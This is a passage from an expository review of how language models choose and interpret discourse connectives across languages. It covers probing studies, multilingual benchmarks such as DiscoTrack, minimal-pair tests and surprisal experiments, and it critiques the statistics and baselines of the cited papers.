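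They then asked five chat models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whether each connective was plausible. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, agreeing with the majority 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual people did a little better, matching the majority about 71% of the time, though their question was slightly harder because it included "neutral" as a third option.

The models were less reliable at recognising that a passage allowed several connectives. People found two or more connectives plausible in 95 of the 125 test passages, so a model that always answered "several" would be right 76% of the time.

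| Method | Accuracy | Passages with several, out of 95 | Passages with at most one, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "several" | 76.0% | 95 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.8% | 90 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.0% | 57 | 23 |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy of the five models, but it missed almost two-thirds of the passages with at most one plausible connective. It tended to call too many connectives plausible, which raises accuracy when most passages allow several. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest accuracy because it tended to call too few plausible. If both kinds of passage have equal weight, Gemini scores 68%, slightly better than GPT-4o-mini's 66%, while always answering "several" would score 50%. So the models can tell the two kinds apart to some extent, but not well enough to warn an editor that a sentence is ambiguous.

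All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Aktaş and Roth (2025), in *Information-Theoretic and Prompt-Based Evaluation of Discourse Connective Edits in Instructional Text Revisions*, tested GPT-4.1-mini on a related question. They found 1,841 revisions in which an editor had replaced one connective with another, most often "but" with "however". Three annotators compared the old and new connectives in 100 of these revisions. Only one connective was acceptable in 19 cases, the two were equally good in 36, and both were acceptable but one was better in the other 45.

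When GPT-4.1-mini sorted the 100 cases into the same five categories as the annotators, it agreed with the majority on 43. Always answering that the connectives were equally good would have matched 36. GPT-4.1-mini did much better when the researchers had it fill the gap several times. In the 19 clear cases, it produced the right connective more often than the wrong one in 14, and the wrong one more often in only one. GPT-2 did about as well. It gave the passage a higher probability with the right connective in 15 of the 19, and never a higher probability with the wrong one. So even an old model can usually choose the right connective when people think only one is possible, but it is harder for a model to judge how much the choice matters.

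### Ambiguity and error

When three people out of ten choose "in other words", they may have found a second reading of the passage, or they may have misunderstood it or answered carelessly. The shares are the same in either case, so a model that matches them gets full marks even when it is reproducing mistakes.

In 2026, Yung and colleagues tried to find out how common such mistakes are. They took 100 English DiscoGeM items that the same three people had answered, and looked for a reason behind each of the 300 answers.

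| Explanation | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Same answer as at least one of the others | 35% |
| The passage allows several readings | 31% |
| Annotation error | 11% |
| Difficulty with a complex sentence | 10% |
| The available connectives didn't suit the passage | 8% |
| Others missed a subtle clue, or relied on it less | 5% |

Of the 65 answers that differed from the other two people's, 31 were reasonable readings of an ambiguous passage. In one item, a man lowers a car window, and in the next sentence, heavy rain is falling and he is annoyed that he has no umbrella. One person chose concession, because the man opened the window despite the rain. Another thought the two things were happening at the same time.

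Other answers were hard to defend. One person chose equivalence (as in "in other words") to link a statement that two people had almost nothing in common to a sentence introducing the mother of one of them. The researchers suspect this person was unsure and picked at random.

Even "no direct relation" can be ambiguous. Two participants often used it when a passage was difficult, so it might mean that the arguments were unrelated or that the person had given up.

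The researchers had to guess people's reasons for their answers because nobody had asked for them. They say that the line between ambiguity and error is blurred. Asking for reasons would help, but it would make the answers slower and more expensive to collect.

Consistency can also help distinguish a person's reading habits from mistakes. Someone who often prefers contrast probably tends to read texts that way, since random mistakes would follow no pattern. Yung and colleagues trained a model to predict individual answers using each person's identity. It was right 44% of the time at the second level, compared with 29% for the best model without this information. But it was right only 25% of the time for the people who most often disagreed with the majority. Some of them may have been careless, or they may have read difficult passages in reasonable but unpredictable ways.

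Yung and Demberg suggest dropping answers that very few people gave. This removes some mistakes, but it can change the scores considerably. In the invented example, one person out of ten chose "also". Dropping that answer leaves "because" with 67% and "in other words" with 33%. Model B gave "also" 20%, so its distance rises from 0.12 to 0.33, while Model A's falls from 0.49 to 0.44. Whether the new scores are fairer depends on whether the person who chose "also" had a good reason.

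## Results from tests in several languages

Early comparisons between languages used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's frozen internal vectors. *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (Koto, Lau and Baldwin, 2021) probed separate versions of BERT for English, Chinese and German. The probe received two sentences or clauses without their connective and had to choose the connective from a list. In English and Chinese it did better than always choosing the same connective would have, but in German there was hardly any difference.

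### BERT in English, Chinese and German

BERT processes a text in 12 layers, and each layer recalculates the vectors produced by the one before. Koto and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer to find out which layers help most in choosing a connective.

The English test had 15 connectives and 1,000 items, sampled from the DisSent collection of sentences from novels. The Chinese test had 22 labels and 168 items, and the German test had 15 labels and 159 items. In Chinese and German, Koto and colleagues replaced every connective that occurred fewer than 12 times with the label "other", which became the most common answer in both languages. The last row of the table is calculated from their published label counts.

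| | English | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 28% | 36% | 44% |
| Layer 4 | 35% | 36% | 43% |
| Layer 6 | 53% | 39% | 43% |
| Layer 9 | 59% | 46% | 44% |
| Layer 10 | 58% | 44% | 45% |
| Layer 12 | 56% | 44% | 38% |
| Always the most common label | 21% | 36% | 43% |

The best Chinese and German scores are 46% and 45%, but the Chinese score is much better evidence that the model helps. The first four Chinese layers score 36%, which is what a probe would get by always answering "other", and the best layers score ten points higher. The best German layer gets only two or three more items right than a constant answer would.

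One way to allow for this is to divide the improvement over the constant answer by the largest improvement possible:

(accuracy − constant-answer accuracy) / (1 − constant-answer accuracy)

The result is 48% for English, 16% for Chinese and 3% for German.

Koto and colleagues conclude that the pattern across layers is largely the same in different languages. For connectives, this is true of English and Chinese, where scores start to climb around the fifth or sixth layer, peak at layers 9 and 11, and drop slightly at the end. The German scores don't climb this way, so they don't support the conclusion, but they aren't strong evidence against it either.

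German BERT may contain information about connectives that this probe did not detect. The German probe had only 900 training examples, compared with 10,000 in English, and 336 of the 900 had the label "other". That label covers rare connectives of every kind, so it has no single meaning for a probe to learn. Koto and colleagues could have measured the effect of the small training set by also training an English probe on 900 examples.

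The test items also differ between languages. In the English example that Koto and colleagues print, "Two men nudged the door open" is followed by "Slipped into the room with him". The second part has no subject, so hardly anything except "and" fits. The second part of their German example also lacks a subject. The answer to the Chinese example is 其中 ("among them"), which links a sentence about companies with accounts at the Bank of China to one about those that have loans from it. None of the 15 English labels is a phrase of this kind. The Chinese labels also include the near-synonyms 但 and 但是, which both mean "but".

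For English, Koto and colleagues compared seven models of different designs. At its best layer, every model did much better than the constant answer. BERT reached 59%, ELECTRA 58%, RoBERTa and BART 54%, ALBERT 53%, GPT-2 52% and T5 46%. A larger BERT reached 63%. This is not far below the 67.5% that Nie and colleagues got from a model they had trained on DisSent for this task, though they used a different sample.

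The ranking is somewhat uncertain because the probe used different inputs for different models. For BERT and ALBERT, it used a single summary vector, and for the other models it used the average of the vectors in each sentence. In BERT's last layers, averaging generally gave lower scores, so it may have put the other models at a disadvantage.

### From English to other languages

A multilingual model might also apply what it learns about discourse in English to other languages. Kurfalı and Östling (2021), in *Probing Multilingual Language Models for Discourse*, tested this with relation labels instead of connectives. They fine-tuned seven models on about 17,000 implicit relations from the English PDTB, then tested them on TED talks in seven other languages without further training. For each pair of arguments, a model had to choose one of the four top-level PDTB senses.

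The best model, XLM-RoBERTa-large, had an F-score of 65.4 in English. In the other languages, for which it had seen no labelled examples, it averaged 52.3, about 80% of its English score. It scored 59.5 in Portuguese, 58.1 in Chinese, 53.8 in Turkish and 53.4 in German, and did worst in Polish, with 42.8.

Similarity to English doesn't explain this order very well, since the model did better in Chinese than in German. Across all five tasks in the study, which included question answering, the average correlation between a language's grammatical similarity to English and the models' scores was 0.46, which Kurfalı and Östling call weak.

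Whether the model was trained on any text in the language matters more. XLM, an older model, was trained on text in 15 languages, including German and Turkish but not Polish. One version scored 44.9 in German and 43.5 in Turkish, but only 20.6 in Polish. The smaller XLM-RoBERTa, whose training text included Polish, scored 40.4 in Polish.

Some of the test sets contain only about 200 relations, so differences of a few points between languages mean little. The scores don't directly measure how well models choose connectives.

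### Ten languages and very few test items

In *Probing of pretrained multilingual models on the knowledge of discourse*, Godunova and Voloshina (2024) tested four multilingual models on connectives in ten languages, including Armenian, Latin and Serbian. Their texts came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated text in more than a hundred languages. They took sentences that opened with a connective, removed the connective, and trained a probe to restore it. They also gave the models six other tasks, such as recognising whether the last sentence of a short text belonged there.

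Godunova and Voloshina conclude from the low scores that models "do not acquire discourse well enough". The connective scores are indeed the lowest of the seven tasks:

| Language | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | mGPT | mT5 | Smallest test set that fits the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 28.6% | 7 |
| Russian | 35.7% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 14 |
| Catalan | 31.3% | 31.3% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 16 |
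| English | 40.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% | 20 |
| Czech | 16.7% | 29.2% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 24 |
| Bulgarian | 22.6% | 29.0% | 16.1% | 25.8% | 31 |
| Armenian | 18.4% | 2.6% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 38 |
| Latin | 7.7% | 15.4% | 3.1% | 7.7% | 65 |
| Turkish | 5.1% | 99.9% | 5.1% | 6.3% | 79, without the 99.9% |
| Serbian | 25.0% | 3.0% | 25.0% | 3.3% | none this small |

The last column is a calculation, not a figure from the paper. In Bulgarian, for example, the four scores match 7, 9, 5 and 8 right answers out of 31. Godunova and Voloshina list 37,620 Bulgarian examples for this task. If they had tested the models on thousands of items, the chance that all four scores would fit a single set of 31 or fewer items would be less than one in 100,000, so they probably scored the models on a very small part of the data.

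If the English test had 20 questions and the French test had seven, most of the differences between models are too small to distinguish from chance. The English scores would be 8, 7, 8 and 9 right answers out of 20, and the 95% interval for 9 out of 20 runs from about 23% to 68%. For three right answers out of seven in French, the interval runs from 10% to 82%.

#### The Turkish score

XLM-RoBERTa scored 99.9% in Turkish, while the other three models scored 5–6%. On a test with fewer than 667 items, a single mistake would bring the score below 99.9%, but the other models' scores are consistent with a test of 79 items. The 99.9% might be a perfect score recorded oddly, since the French scores on another task are 33.3%, 66.7%, 99.8% and 66.7%, which look like one, two, three and two correct answers out of three, with the perfect score recorded as 99.8%.

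It is hard to believe that XLM-RoBERTa restored every Turkish connective while three other models missed nearly all of them, and an error in the data or the scoring is the more likely explanation. Godunova and Voloshina suggest instead that XLM-RoBERTa handles complicated Turkish texts better because its training hid different words each time a sentence was repeated. But the model had the same training in every language, and it scored only 2.6% in Armenian.

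The Turkish result also changes the ranking of the models. Godunova and Voloshina report that XLM-RoBERTa was the best at predicting connectives, and its average over the ten languages is the highest, at 31%. Without Turkish, its average falls to 23%, behind mBERT (27%) and mGPT (25%).

#### Low scores without a baseline

Godunova and Voloshina don't report how many connectives the classifier had to choose from in each language, or how often the most common one occurred. They kept rare connectives because some languages had little data, so the lists may have been long. A score of 40% would be impressive with 50 equally common connectives, but poor if half of the sentences originally began with "and", because always answering "and" would score 50%.

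The English models scored 78–89% on recognising story endings, about twice as high as on connectives. But the story task has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Godunova and Voloshina also took the wrong endings from other documents, so a classifier can reject many of them because the topic changes, without following the story.

The sample connective item also has several natural answers. The first sentence is "Obviously because I want to vote" and the second is "If anyone else has voted, what did you guys vote for?" The right answer is "And", but "So", "But" and "Also" would be equally natural, so a person who didn't know the original would have to guess. If many items are like this, a low score is weak evidence of how much a model knows about discourse.

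The results are therefore too weak to support the paper's conclusion about discourse, though they don't show that these models are good at discourse. They are also too weak to support its conclusion that models do about equally well in widely used languages and in those with little data.

### Supplying unstated connectives in seven languages

In DiscoTrack, Bu and colleagues prompted models to supply unstated connectives in seven languages, with and without a few solved examples. The models chose a connective from a list or answered "no implicit connective".

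The table compares GPT-5 with the much smaller mt0-XL.

| Language | Items | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, examples | mt0-XL, no examples | mt0-XL, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 500 | 21.2% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| German | 301 | 14.0% | 24.9% | 29.2% | 28.9% |
| Polish | 326 | 8.9% | 21.2% | 30.4% | 38.3% |
| Portuguese | 316 | 1.8% | 12.6% | 17.7% | 14.6% |
| Russian | 296 | 15.2% | 20.3% | 8.1% | 23.3% |
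| Turkish | 342 | 8.5% | 20.2% | 28.1% | 1.8% |
| Chinese | 500 | 12.6% | 39.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% |

On one DiscoTrack task in Polish, mt0-XL scored more than three times as high as GPT-5 when neither model was given examples. mt0-XL is unlikely to be better at Polish in general, since it scored zero in Polish and in nearly every other language on another DiscoTrack task, marking the connectives already present in a sentence.

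In Turkish, mt0-XL went from 96 right answers to six when Bu and colleagues added examples to the prompt. The model probably gave nearly the same answer to every item, and the examples changed which answer it gave. A model that chose connectives for their meaning wouldn't lose nearly all its right answers because of a few examples.

#### How often "no connective" is right

This stock answer may be "no implicit connective". Bu and colleagues don't report how often it is correct, but the number of items is a clue. *TED-MDB Lexicons* (Kurfalı, Özer and colleagues, 2020) describes a corpus of six TED talks and their translations, which native speakers annotated in the PDTB style. Three kinds of sentence pair in the corpus might become DiscoTrack items. In the first kind, the annotators inserted a connective. In the other two, they inserted nothing, either because the second sentence only says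 more about a person or thing in the first, or because the two sentences are unrelated.

For four languages, the total of these three kinds comes close to the number of items in DiscoTrack:

| Language | Items in DiscoTrack | Pairs in the TED corpus | Of these, pairs with no connective |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 301 | 303 | 89 (29%) |
| Polish | 326 | 351 | 156 (44%) |
| Portuguese | 316 | 327 | 71 (22%) |
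| Russian | 296 | 308 | 87 (28%) |

If the items do come from this corpus, a model could score about 29% in German by always answering "no implicit connective". That answer is correct for 89 German pairs in the corpus, while mt0-XL got 88 items right without examples and 87 with them. In Polish, always giving that answer would score at least 40%, even if every pair missing from DiscoTrack had no implicit connective. That is slightly more than mt0-XL's better score.

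In Russian, two small models each got exactly 69 items right, mt0-XL with examples and Aya-Expanse without them. Both may have given the same single answer to every item, but ties also happen by chance. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both scored 24.4% in English with examples, and there is no reason to think that either always gave the same answer.

The evidence for a link to the TED corpus is circumstantial because it comes from the counts. Each model's individual answers would settle the question, since they would show how often it chose "no implicit connective".

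#### What GPT-5 may have done instead

GPT-5 scored lower than this constant answer would in German, Polish and Russian, even when it was given examples. This may be because it usually supplied a connective. It was prompted for "the implicit discourse connective" between the two texts, and the option of giving none appeared only at the end of the prompt.

A connective is also a reasonable answer for many of the pairs where PDTB annotators insert none. In the invented pair "Maria Silva runs the clinic. She trained in Lisbon.", the second sentence just adds something about Maria, so an annotator would not insert a connective. A model that answered "and" or "also" would be marked wrong, although neither word misrepresents how the sentences are related.

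This could account for much of the gap between languages. If GPT-5 always supplied a connective, its 42 right answers in German would all come from the roughly 210 items that have one, giving a score of about 20% on those items. In Polish, 29 right answers out of 170 to 195 such items would give 15–17%. Both scores are much closer to its English score of 21.2% than the published 14.0% and 8.9%. Its English score would also rise, because some of the English items have no connective either.

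GPT-5 probably learned the annotators' preferences from the solved examples. Its score in Chinese rose from 12.6% to 39.8%. Knowing the preferences would have helped especially in Chinese if a few connectives account for most of the answers or if the list has pairs like 但 and 但是, which both mean "but".

Some of the published scores also seem to be listed under the wrong language. GPT-4o-mini's Chinese scores are 5.41% and 17.57%, but neither is possible with 500 items, where each right answer is worth 0.2 percentage points. Both are possible with 296 items, the number in Russian. GPT-5's Portuguese scores are likewise impossible with the 316 Portuguese items but possible with 326, the number in Polish, so its surprisingly low 1.8% in Portuguese is best ignored.

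#### Relation labels and visible connectives

GPT-5 did much better when Bu and colleagues asked it to name the relation, from 17 labels such as "causal", "concession" and "purpose", instead of supplying a connective. Without examples, it was right 51% of the time in Polish and 65% in Russian, compared with 8.9% and 15.2% for connectives. The two tasks aren't equally hard, because the items were different and some contained a connective that gave the relation away. Still, GPT-5 could hardly have done this well if it couldn't follow the Polish or Russian texts.

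GPT-5's most frequent mistake, made 222 times, was to label a "causal" relation "explanation". Bu and colleagues illustrate the difference with "Kim fell because Mary pushed her", where one event causes another, and "this hat will fit because I've had the same one before", where the speaker gives a reason for believing something. Both examples use "because", so a model that confuses the two labels could still choose the right connective.

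Solved examples raised GPT-5's overall score on unstated connectives from 11.7% to 23.3% but lowered its score on relation labels from 48.0% to 38.4%. A better understanding of the passages should have raised both scores, so the examples more likely helped GPT-5 match the annotators' habits in the first task and misled it in the second.

In another task, the model had to mark the connectives already in a sentence by returning the whole sentence with curly brackets around each one, as in "{If} you prefer larger cupcakes, {then} add a half a cup". It also had to agree with the annotators about what counts as a connective. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 61% in German, 56% in Italian and 47% in English, but only 8% in Thai. The Thai score may partly reflect formatting or the Thai list of connectives, and not just how well GPT-5 reads Thai.

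### Newer models

The multilingual tests of 2026 have mostly used relation labels. *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2026) combines 52 datasets in five kinds of task, from ordering events to deciding what "just" means in a sentence. Its multilingual relation data come from the DISRPT shared task, which is also a source for DiscoTrack. Li and Carenini tested models that reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 series and GPT-5-mini. The models were strong at calculations with times and dates but struggled to classify the relations between parts of a text. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.

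*Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (2026) compares Llamipa, a parser trained to label discourse relations, with prompted models including GPT-5.5, the most recent model in these tests. On dialogues translated from English into Japanese, Llamipa had a weighted F-score of about 0.79, while none of the prompted models scored above 0.72. The prompted models were better at recognising conditions and explanations, which "if" and "because" can signal in English.

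Training on annotated examples helps in other languages too. According to Zeldes, the best system in the DISRPT shared task, DeDisCo, labels 76% of relations correctly across all 16 languages. It scores 79% on one Portuguese dataset and 76% on a Chinese one. GPT-5 scored 48% in DiscoTrack, but on different items, so the results aren't directly comparable. DeDisCo also had the advantage of learning from many examples how annotators use each label.

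None of these results show how often a 2026 model would choose the right connective. A model that can name a relation may still choose a word that doesn't signal it in Polish or Turkish, or one that signals it but doesn't fit the sentence.

### Comparing scores between languages

DiscoTrack may be stricter in Polish than in English, because of the texts or the annotators. GPT-5's higher score in English therefore doesn't show that it handles connectives better in that language.

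The TED corpus contains the same talks in every language, but a separate team annotated each translation. The Polish team left 156 pairs without a connective, and the Portuguese team left 71. The difference comes partly from the translations and partly from how each team interpreted the instructions. A model that always answered "no implicit connective" would score about twice as high in Polish as in Portuguese.

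Translators also change connectives. In one talk, the English speaker says "by investing sustainably, we're doing two things", while the Portuguese version begins with "Quando investimos na sustentabilidade" ("When we invest in sustainability"). If a test removed these connectives, the correct answer would be "by" in English and "quando" in Portuguese. Where there is no visible connective, readers of a translation may infer a different relation from readers of the original, as Yung and colleagues found in DiscoGeM 2.0.

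Results from two tests in the same language may not be comparable if the tests are scored differently. BERTimbau's first choice was always right in the Brazilian Portuguese test, which accepted any word that made sense. GPT-4o-mini scored about 19% on DiscoTrack's Portuguese items, where only the recorded answer counted as correct.

Human scores for each language would help to show whether low scores come from hard items or weak models. Bu and colleagues tested people on only 30 items, all in English, so nobody knows how well Polish speakers would do on the Polish items. If they also often added a connective where the annotators had left it out, GPT-5's low score would look much less like a failure.

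Comparisons within a language are safer because the items stay the same. In Polish, solved examples raised GPT-5's score from 29 to 69 right answers out of 326, far too large a change to be due to chance. Researchers can also compare how scores change across a model's layers, as Koto and colleagues did, if the scores are clearly above what always giving the same answer would earn. The transfer results from Kurfalı and Östling allow a rough comparison between languages, since most of the texts are translations of the same talks and one model labelled them all. The 17-point difference between Portuguese and Polish probably isn't due to chance, but it could come from the annotators as well as from the model.

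To compare how well a model handles connectives in two languages, researchers would need at least to know, for each language, the score from always giving the same answer and the score people get, and to treat synonyms the same way when scoring both. They could also write items that allow fewer possible answers, as other researchers have done with short stories in Italian and Mandarin.

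## Tests in which only the meaning decides the connective

Minimal pairs avoid the problem of gaps with several good answers, because the researcher only checks whether the model changes its connective when the meaning changes. "It was raining, ___ we stayed in" needs a connective like "so", while "It was raining, ___ we went out" needs one like "but". The candidates should all be causal or concessive, because "and" would fit both sentences. It then doesn't matter whether the model answers "but" or "yet" in the second sentence, as long as it doesn't answer "so" in both.

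Gaps where only the meaning decides the connective are uncommon in ordinary text. Aktaş and Roth compared an old connective with its replacement in 100 wikiHow revisions, and only 19 had a single acceptable answer. Researchers therefore usually write minimal pairs themselves or adapt them from experiments on human readers.

### Pair accuracy

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both members right. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines the same score for groups of any size and calls it contrast consistency.

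The usual chance level for getting both passages right is 25%, because a model that chooses at random between cause and concession is right on each passage half the time, and ½ × ½ = 25%. This assumes that the two answers are equally likely and that the two choices are independent. If the model picks concession with probability p whatever the passage, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is 0.5 but only 9% when p is 0.9.

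The assumption of independence is the bigger problem, because the models in these tests pick the most probable connective rather than choosing at random. A model that can't distinguish the two passages chooses the same one for both, so it gets none of the pairs right. A score of 10% is below "chance", but it can still be a sign that the model can distinguish the passages.

Accuracy on single items also limits pair accuracy, as *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) shows. A model that gets 60% of the items right can have a pair accuracy anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how its right answers are distributed across the pairs.

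For a model that does well, the score can be only a little lower when both items in a pair must be right than when items are scored singly. *Back to Square One* (2021) rescored a version of RoBERTa-large on Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences where a small change alters what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen, but it refers to the demonstrators if "feared" becomes "advocated". The model was right on 89.7% of the sentences and 79.4% of the pairs, close to the 80% expected if its mistakes on the two sentences were independent.

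### Glasses and shoes

The drop was far larger in the 30 pairs that Pandia and colleagues adapted in 2021, such as one in which Mr. Brown needs glasses more urgently than shoes. To be scored as right, the model's top choice had to be "so" or "therefore" if he went to the optician, and "however", "instead" or "nevertheless" if he went to the shoe store.

The table gives the results as numbers of pairs out of 30. The last column is calculated from the published percentages, which are rounded.

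| Model | Right on concession | Right on cause | Right on both | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| BERT-large | 18 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 13 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| ALBERT-base | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ALBERT-large | 18 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 16 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 17 | 21 | 9 | 1 |

BERT-base was right on 73% of the concession items but did not get both items right in any pair. It had 30 right answers across the 30 pairs, so it must have had exactly one right in each. In 22 pairs it chose a concessive connective for both versions, and in the other eight it chose a causal one for both. The 73% therefore measures only how often BERT-base preferred concessive connectives.

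ALBERT-xxlarge had the best pair accuracy, at 30%. Pandia and colleagues point out that this is barely above 25%, but that comparison understates how well the model responded to meaning. It switched between the two kinds of connective in ten pairs and switched the right way in nine, a result that would occur only about 1% of the time if the direction of each switch were random. So ALBERT-xxlarge did respond to the meaning in some pairs, although in the other 20 it chose the same kind of connective both times. RoBERTa-base switched in four pairs and was wrong every time.

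Pair accuracy also misses changes that don't affect the top answer. Suppose a model gives the concessive connectives a combined probability of 0.95 for the shoe store and 0.60 for the optician. The probability has moved the right way, but the model still answers "however" for both and gets no credit.

### "And" meaning "and then"

"Jane got into bed and brushed her teeth" sounds odd because "and" suggests that the events happened in that order. Linguists call this kind of unstated suggestion an implicature. Speakers can reinforce an implicature, for example with "which is to say", or cancel it with "in fact".

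Pandia and colleagues built 160 pairs on this idea. In one pair, both sentences begin "Maggie did the paperwork by hand and the company bought new computers". The first continues with "which is to say" and the second with "in fact", and each then repeats the two events with a gap between them. The model should prefer "before" in the first sentence, because "which is to say" introduces a restatement of the suggested order, and "after" in the second, because "in fact" cancels that order.

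Pair accuracy ranged from 2% to 20%. ALBERT-xlarge was right on 98% of the reinforcements and 6% of the cancellations, so it answered "before" almost every time. But some models did respond to the difference between reinforcements and cancellations. ALBERT-large, which had the top score, switched its answer in about 32 pairs, and the percentages imply that hardly any switches were in the wrong direction. RoBERTa-large switched the wrong way in about 22% of the pairs and the right way in 4%.

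These scores are hard to interpret because nobody gave the same items to people. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that the passages are somewhat complex and that their standard comes from linguistic theory and related experiments. I doubt people would score close to 100%. "In fact" can introduce a more exact version of what came before, as in "It was cold, in fact freezing", and on that reading "before" is fine in both versions of the Maggie passage. "Before" also gives the more likely order of events, since people tend to stop doing paperwork by hand once they have computers. A sensible reader could easily answer "before" for both versions and so fail the pair.

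The glasses and shoes pairs also have no human scores, but scores are less necessary here because few readers would choose "therefore" when the glasses are more urgent and Mr. Brown goes to a shoe store.

A follow-up test has a similar weakness. Pandia and colleagues replaced "and" with "and then" in the first half of each passage. They expected this to make "after" less probable in the cancellations, where it would now contradict the text, and "before" less probable in the reinforcements, where it would now repeat the text. Guessing would match these expectations 50% of the time, but the models matched them at most 3% of the time, except for RoBERTa-large, which reached 21% on reinforcements. These results are too consistent to be guesswork, and perhaps "then" makes other time words more likely. The expectation for the reinforcements is also doubtful, because "which is to say" normally introduces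 a restatement.

### Whether a wrong connective surprises a model

Beyer and colleagues ran their test with swapped connectives on the smallest GPT-2 and on DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on Reddit conversations. Each score below is the share of passages in which the model assigned the rest of the text a lower probability after the replacement connective than after the original, so guessing would give 50%.

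| Original connective | Replacement | GPT-2 | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| since (time) | although | 96% | 95% |
| although (concession) | since | 86% | 82% |
| since (cause) | although | 61% | 66% |
| though (concession) | although | 43% | 37% |

The low scores in the last row are expected, since "though" and "although" mean the same thing. In the two middle rows, GPT-2 usually detected the swap when "since" replaced "although", but much less often when "although" replaced a causal "since". This may be because GPT-2 assigns slightly higher probability to most text after "although", which would make the first swap easier to detect and the second harder. The two scores average about 73%, so GPT-2 does seem to detect some wrong connectives, but swapping the connective alone can't separate this ability from a general preference for one connective.

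The paper also understates GPT-2's average scores for causal connectives. It reports 0.52 for causal "as" and 0.66 for causal "since", but the individual scores average 0.61 and 0.78. Beyer and colleagues seem to have divided each total by seven, the number of connectives, instead of six, the number of replacements tested for each. Some of the samples are also small. All the scores for causal "as" are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 passages, so GPT-2's score of 28% when "since" replaced "as" was probably seven out of 25.

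They had no human judgements to compare with, though they planned to collect some.

### Reversed expectations in English

Researchers can separate understanding from a general preference by varying both the connective and the events. *Investigating the Effect of Discourse Connectives on Transformer Surprisal* (Cong, Chersoni and colleagues, 2023) does this with stories from a 2015 experiment by Xiang and Kuperberg. In one story, Liz either aces or fails a history exam. The last sentence is "She went home and celebrated wildly", with or without "Even so" at the start. Celebrating makes sense after she aces the exam if there is no connective, and after she fails it if the sentence starts with "Even so".

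Cong and colleagues measured the surprisal of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, at "celebrated", which is the same word in every version. They also tried "however" in place of "even so". The table uses the Liz story as an example, but its scores are averages over all the stories, calculated from the published differences with the first row set to zero.

| Exam | Connective | Human coherence rating (1–5) | Extra surprisal in GPT-Neo |
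|---|---|---|---|
| aced | none | 4.8 | 0 |
| failed | none | 1.7 | 2.14 |
| aced | even so | 2.4 | 1.43 |
| failed | even so | 3.3 | 0.89 |
| aced | however | not collected | 2.08 |
| failed | however | not collected | 1.23 |

Across the four versions that people rated, GPT-Neo's surprisal is always higher where the ratings are lower. Without a connective, its surprisal at celebrating is much higher if Liz failed the exam than if she aced it. With "even so", it is higher by 0.54 if she aced it. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, shows a smaller reversal of 0.23 that could be due to chance. DistilGPT-2, which is smaller still, shows a slight difference in the wrong direction.

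Cong and colleagues conclude that the effects of the connective disappear with "however", which fits the theory that "however" signals a contrast without denying an expectation. Their conclusion seems to rest on the overall effect of adding a connective, not on the reversal. The reversal was larger with "however", at 0.86 in GPT-Neo, and was statistically significant in all three models. That isn't surprising, since "She failed it. However, she went home and celebrated wildly" reads well.

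### Italian and Mandarin stories

Britton and colleagues (2024), in *On the influence of discourse connectives on the predictions of humans*, translated the stories into Italian and Mandarin. They translated "even so" as "nonostante ciò" and 即使如此, and "however" as "tuttavia" and 但是. They analysed data from 133 Italian and 120 Mandarin speakers, who read the stories one word at a time, pressing a key for each word, and then rated how plausible each story was from 1 to 7.

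The ratings showed the reversal in both languages. People found it more plausible that someone would fail a test and celebrate when a connective prepared them for it. In Italian, stories with a connective in the right place also scored clearly higher than stories with one in the wrong place. In Mandarin this difference was much smaller, so the connective seems to have made stories more acceptable whether it was in the right place or the wrong one.

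Reading times didn't match the plausibility ratings. By the end of the last sentence, readers of both languages had slowed down for implausible stories, but also for stories with connectives. So they mostly took longer to read "she failed, even so she celebrated" than "she failed, she celebrated", although they rated the version with the connective as more plausible. The exception was Mandarin "however", where the difference wasn't significant. Britton and colleagues think reversing an expectation takes effort, even when the result makes sense.

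Britton and colleagues then measured surprisal at the main verb of the last clause, using a small GPT-2 for each language. The Mandarin model's surprisal was higher in implausible stories and in stories with connectives, where people also read the verbs more slowly. But its surprisal at "celebrated" was about the same in "she failed, she celebrated" and "she failed, even so she celebrated". They count this as a failure to reverse the expectation.

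People's reading times also failed by that standard, though, because the reversal appeared only in the ratings that people gave after finishing the story. Surprisal is supposed to predict reading times, so a fairer comparison with the ratings would have a model rate whole stories. The Mandarin model may also have been sensitive to "even so", because its surprisal at celebrating was higher after "she aced it, even so" than after "she failed it" with no connective.

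The Italian model did much worse and showed no effect of plausibility. Britton and colleagues repeated the test with Italian and Mandarin versions of Llama-2-7B, a model more than 50 times as large, and the pattern hardly changed. They suspect the Italian tokenizer is the cause, because it splits 45% of the Italian verbs into pieces, compared with 14% of the verbs in the English test, and split verbs had unusually high surprisal. But the Mandarin tokenizer splits 77% of the verbs, apparently without the same harm. And if the verb is the same in every version of an Italian story, as it is in English, splitting it should raise its surprisal in all of them, so it is less clear why that would hide the difference between plausible and implausible stories.

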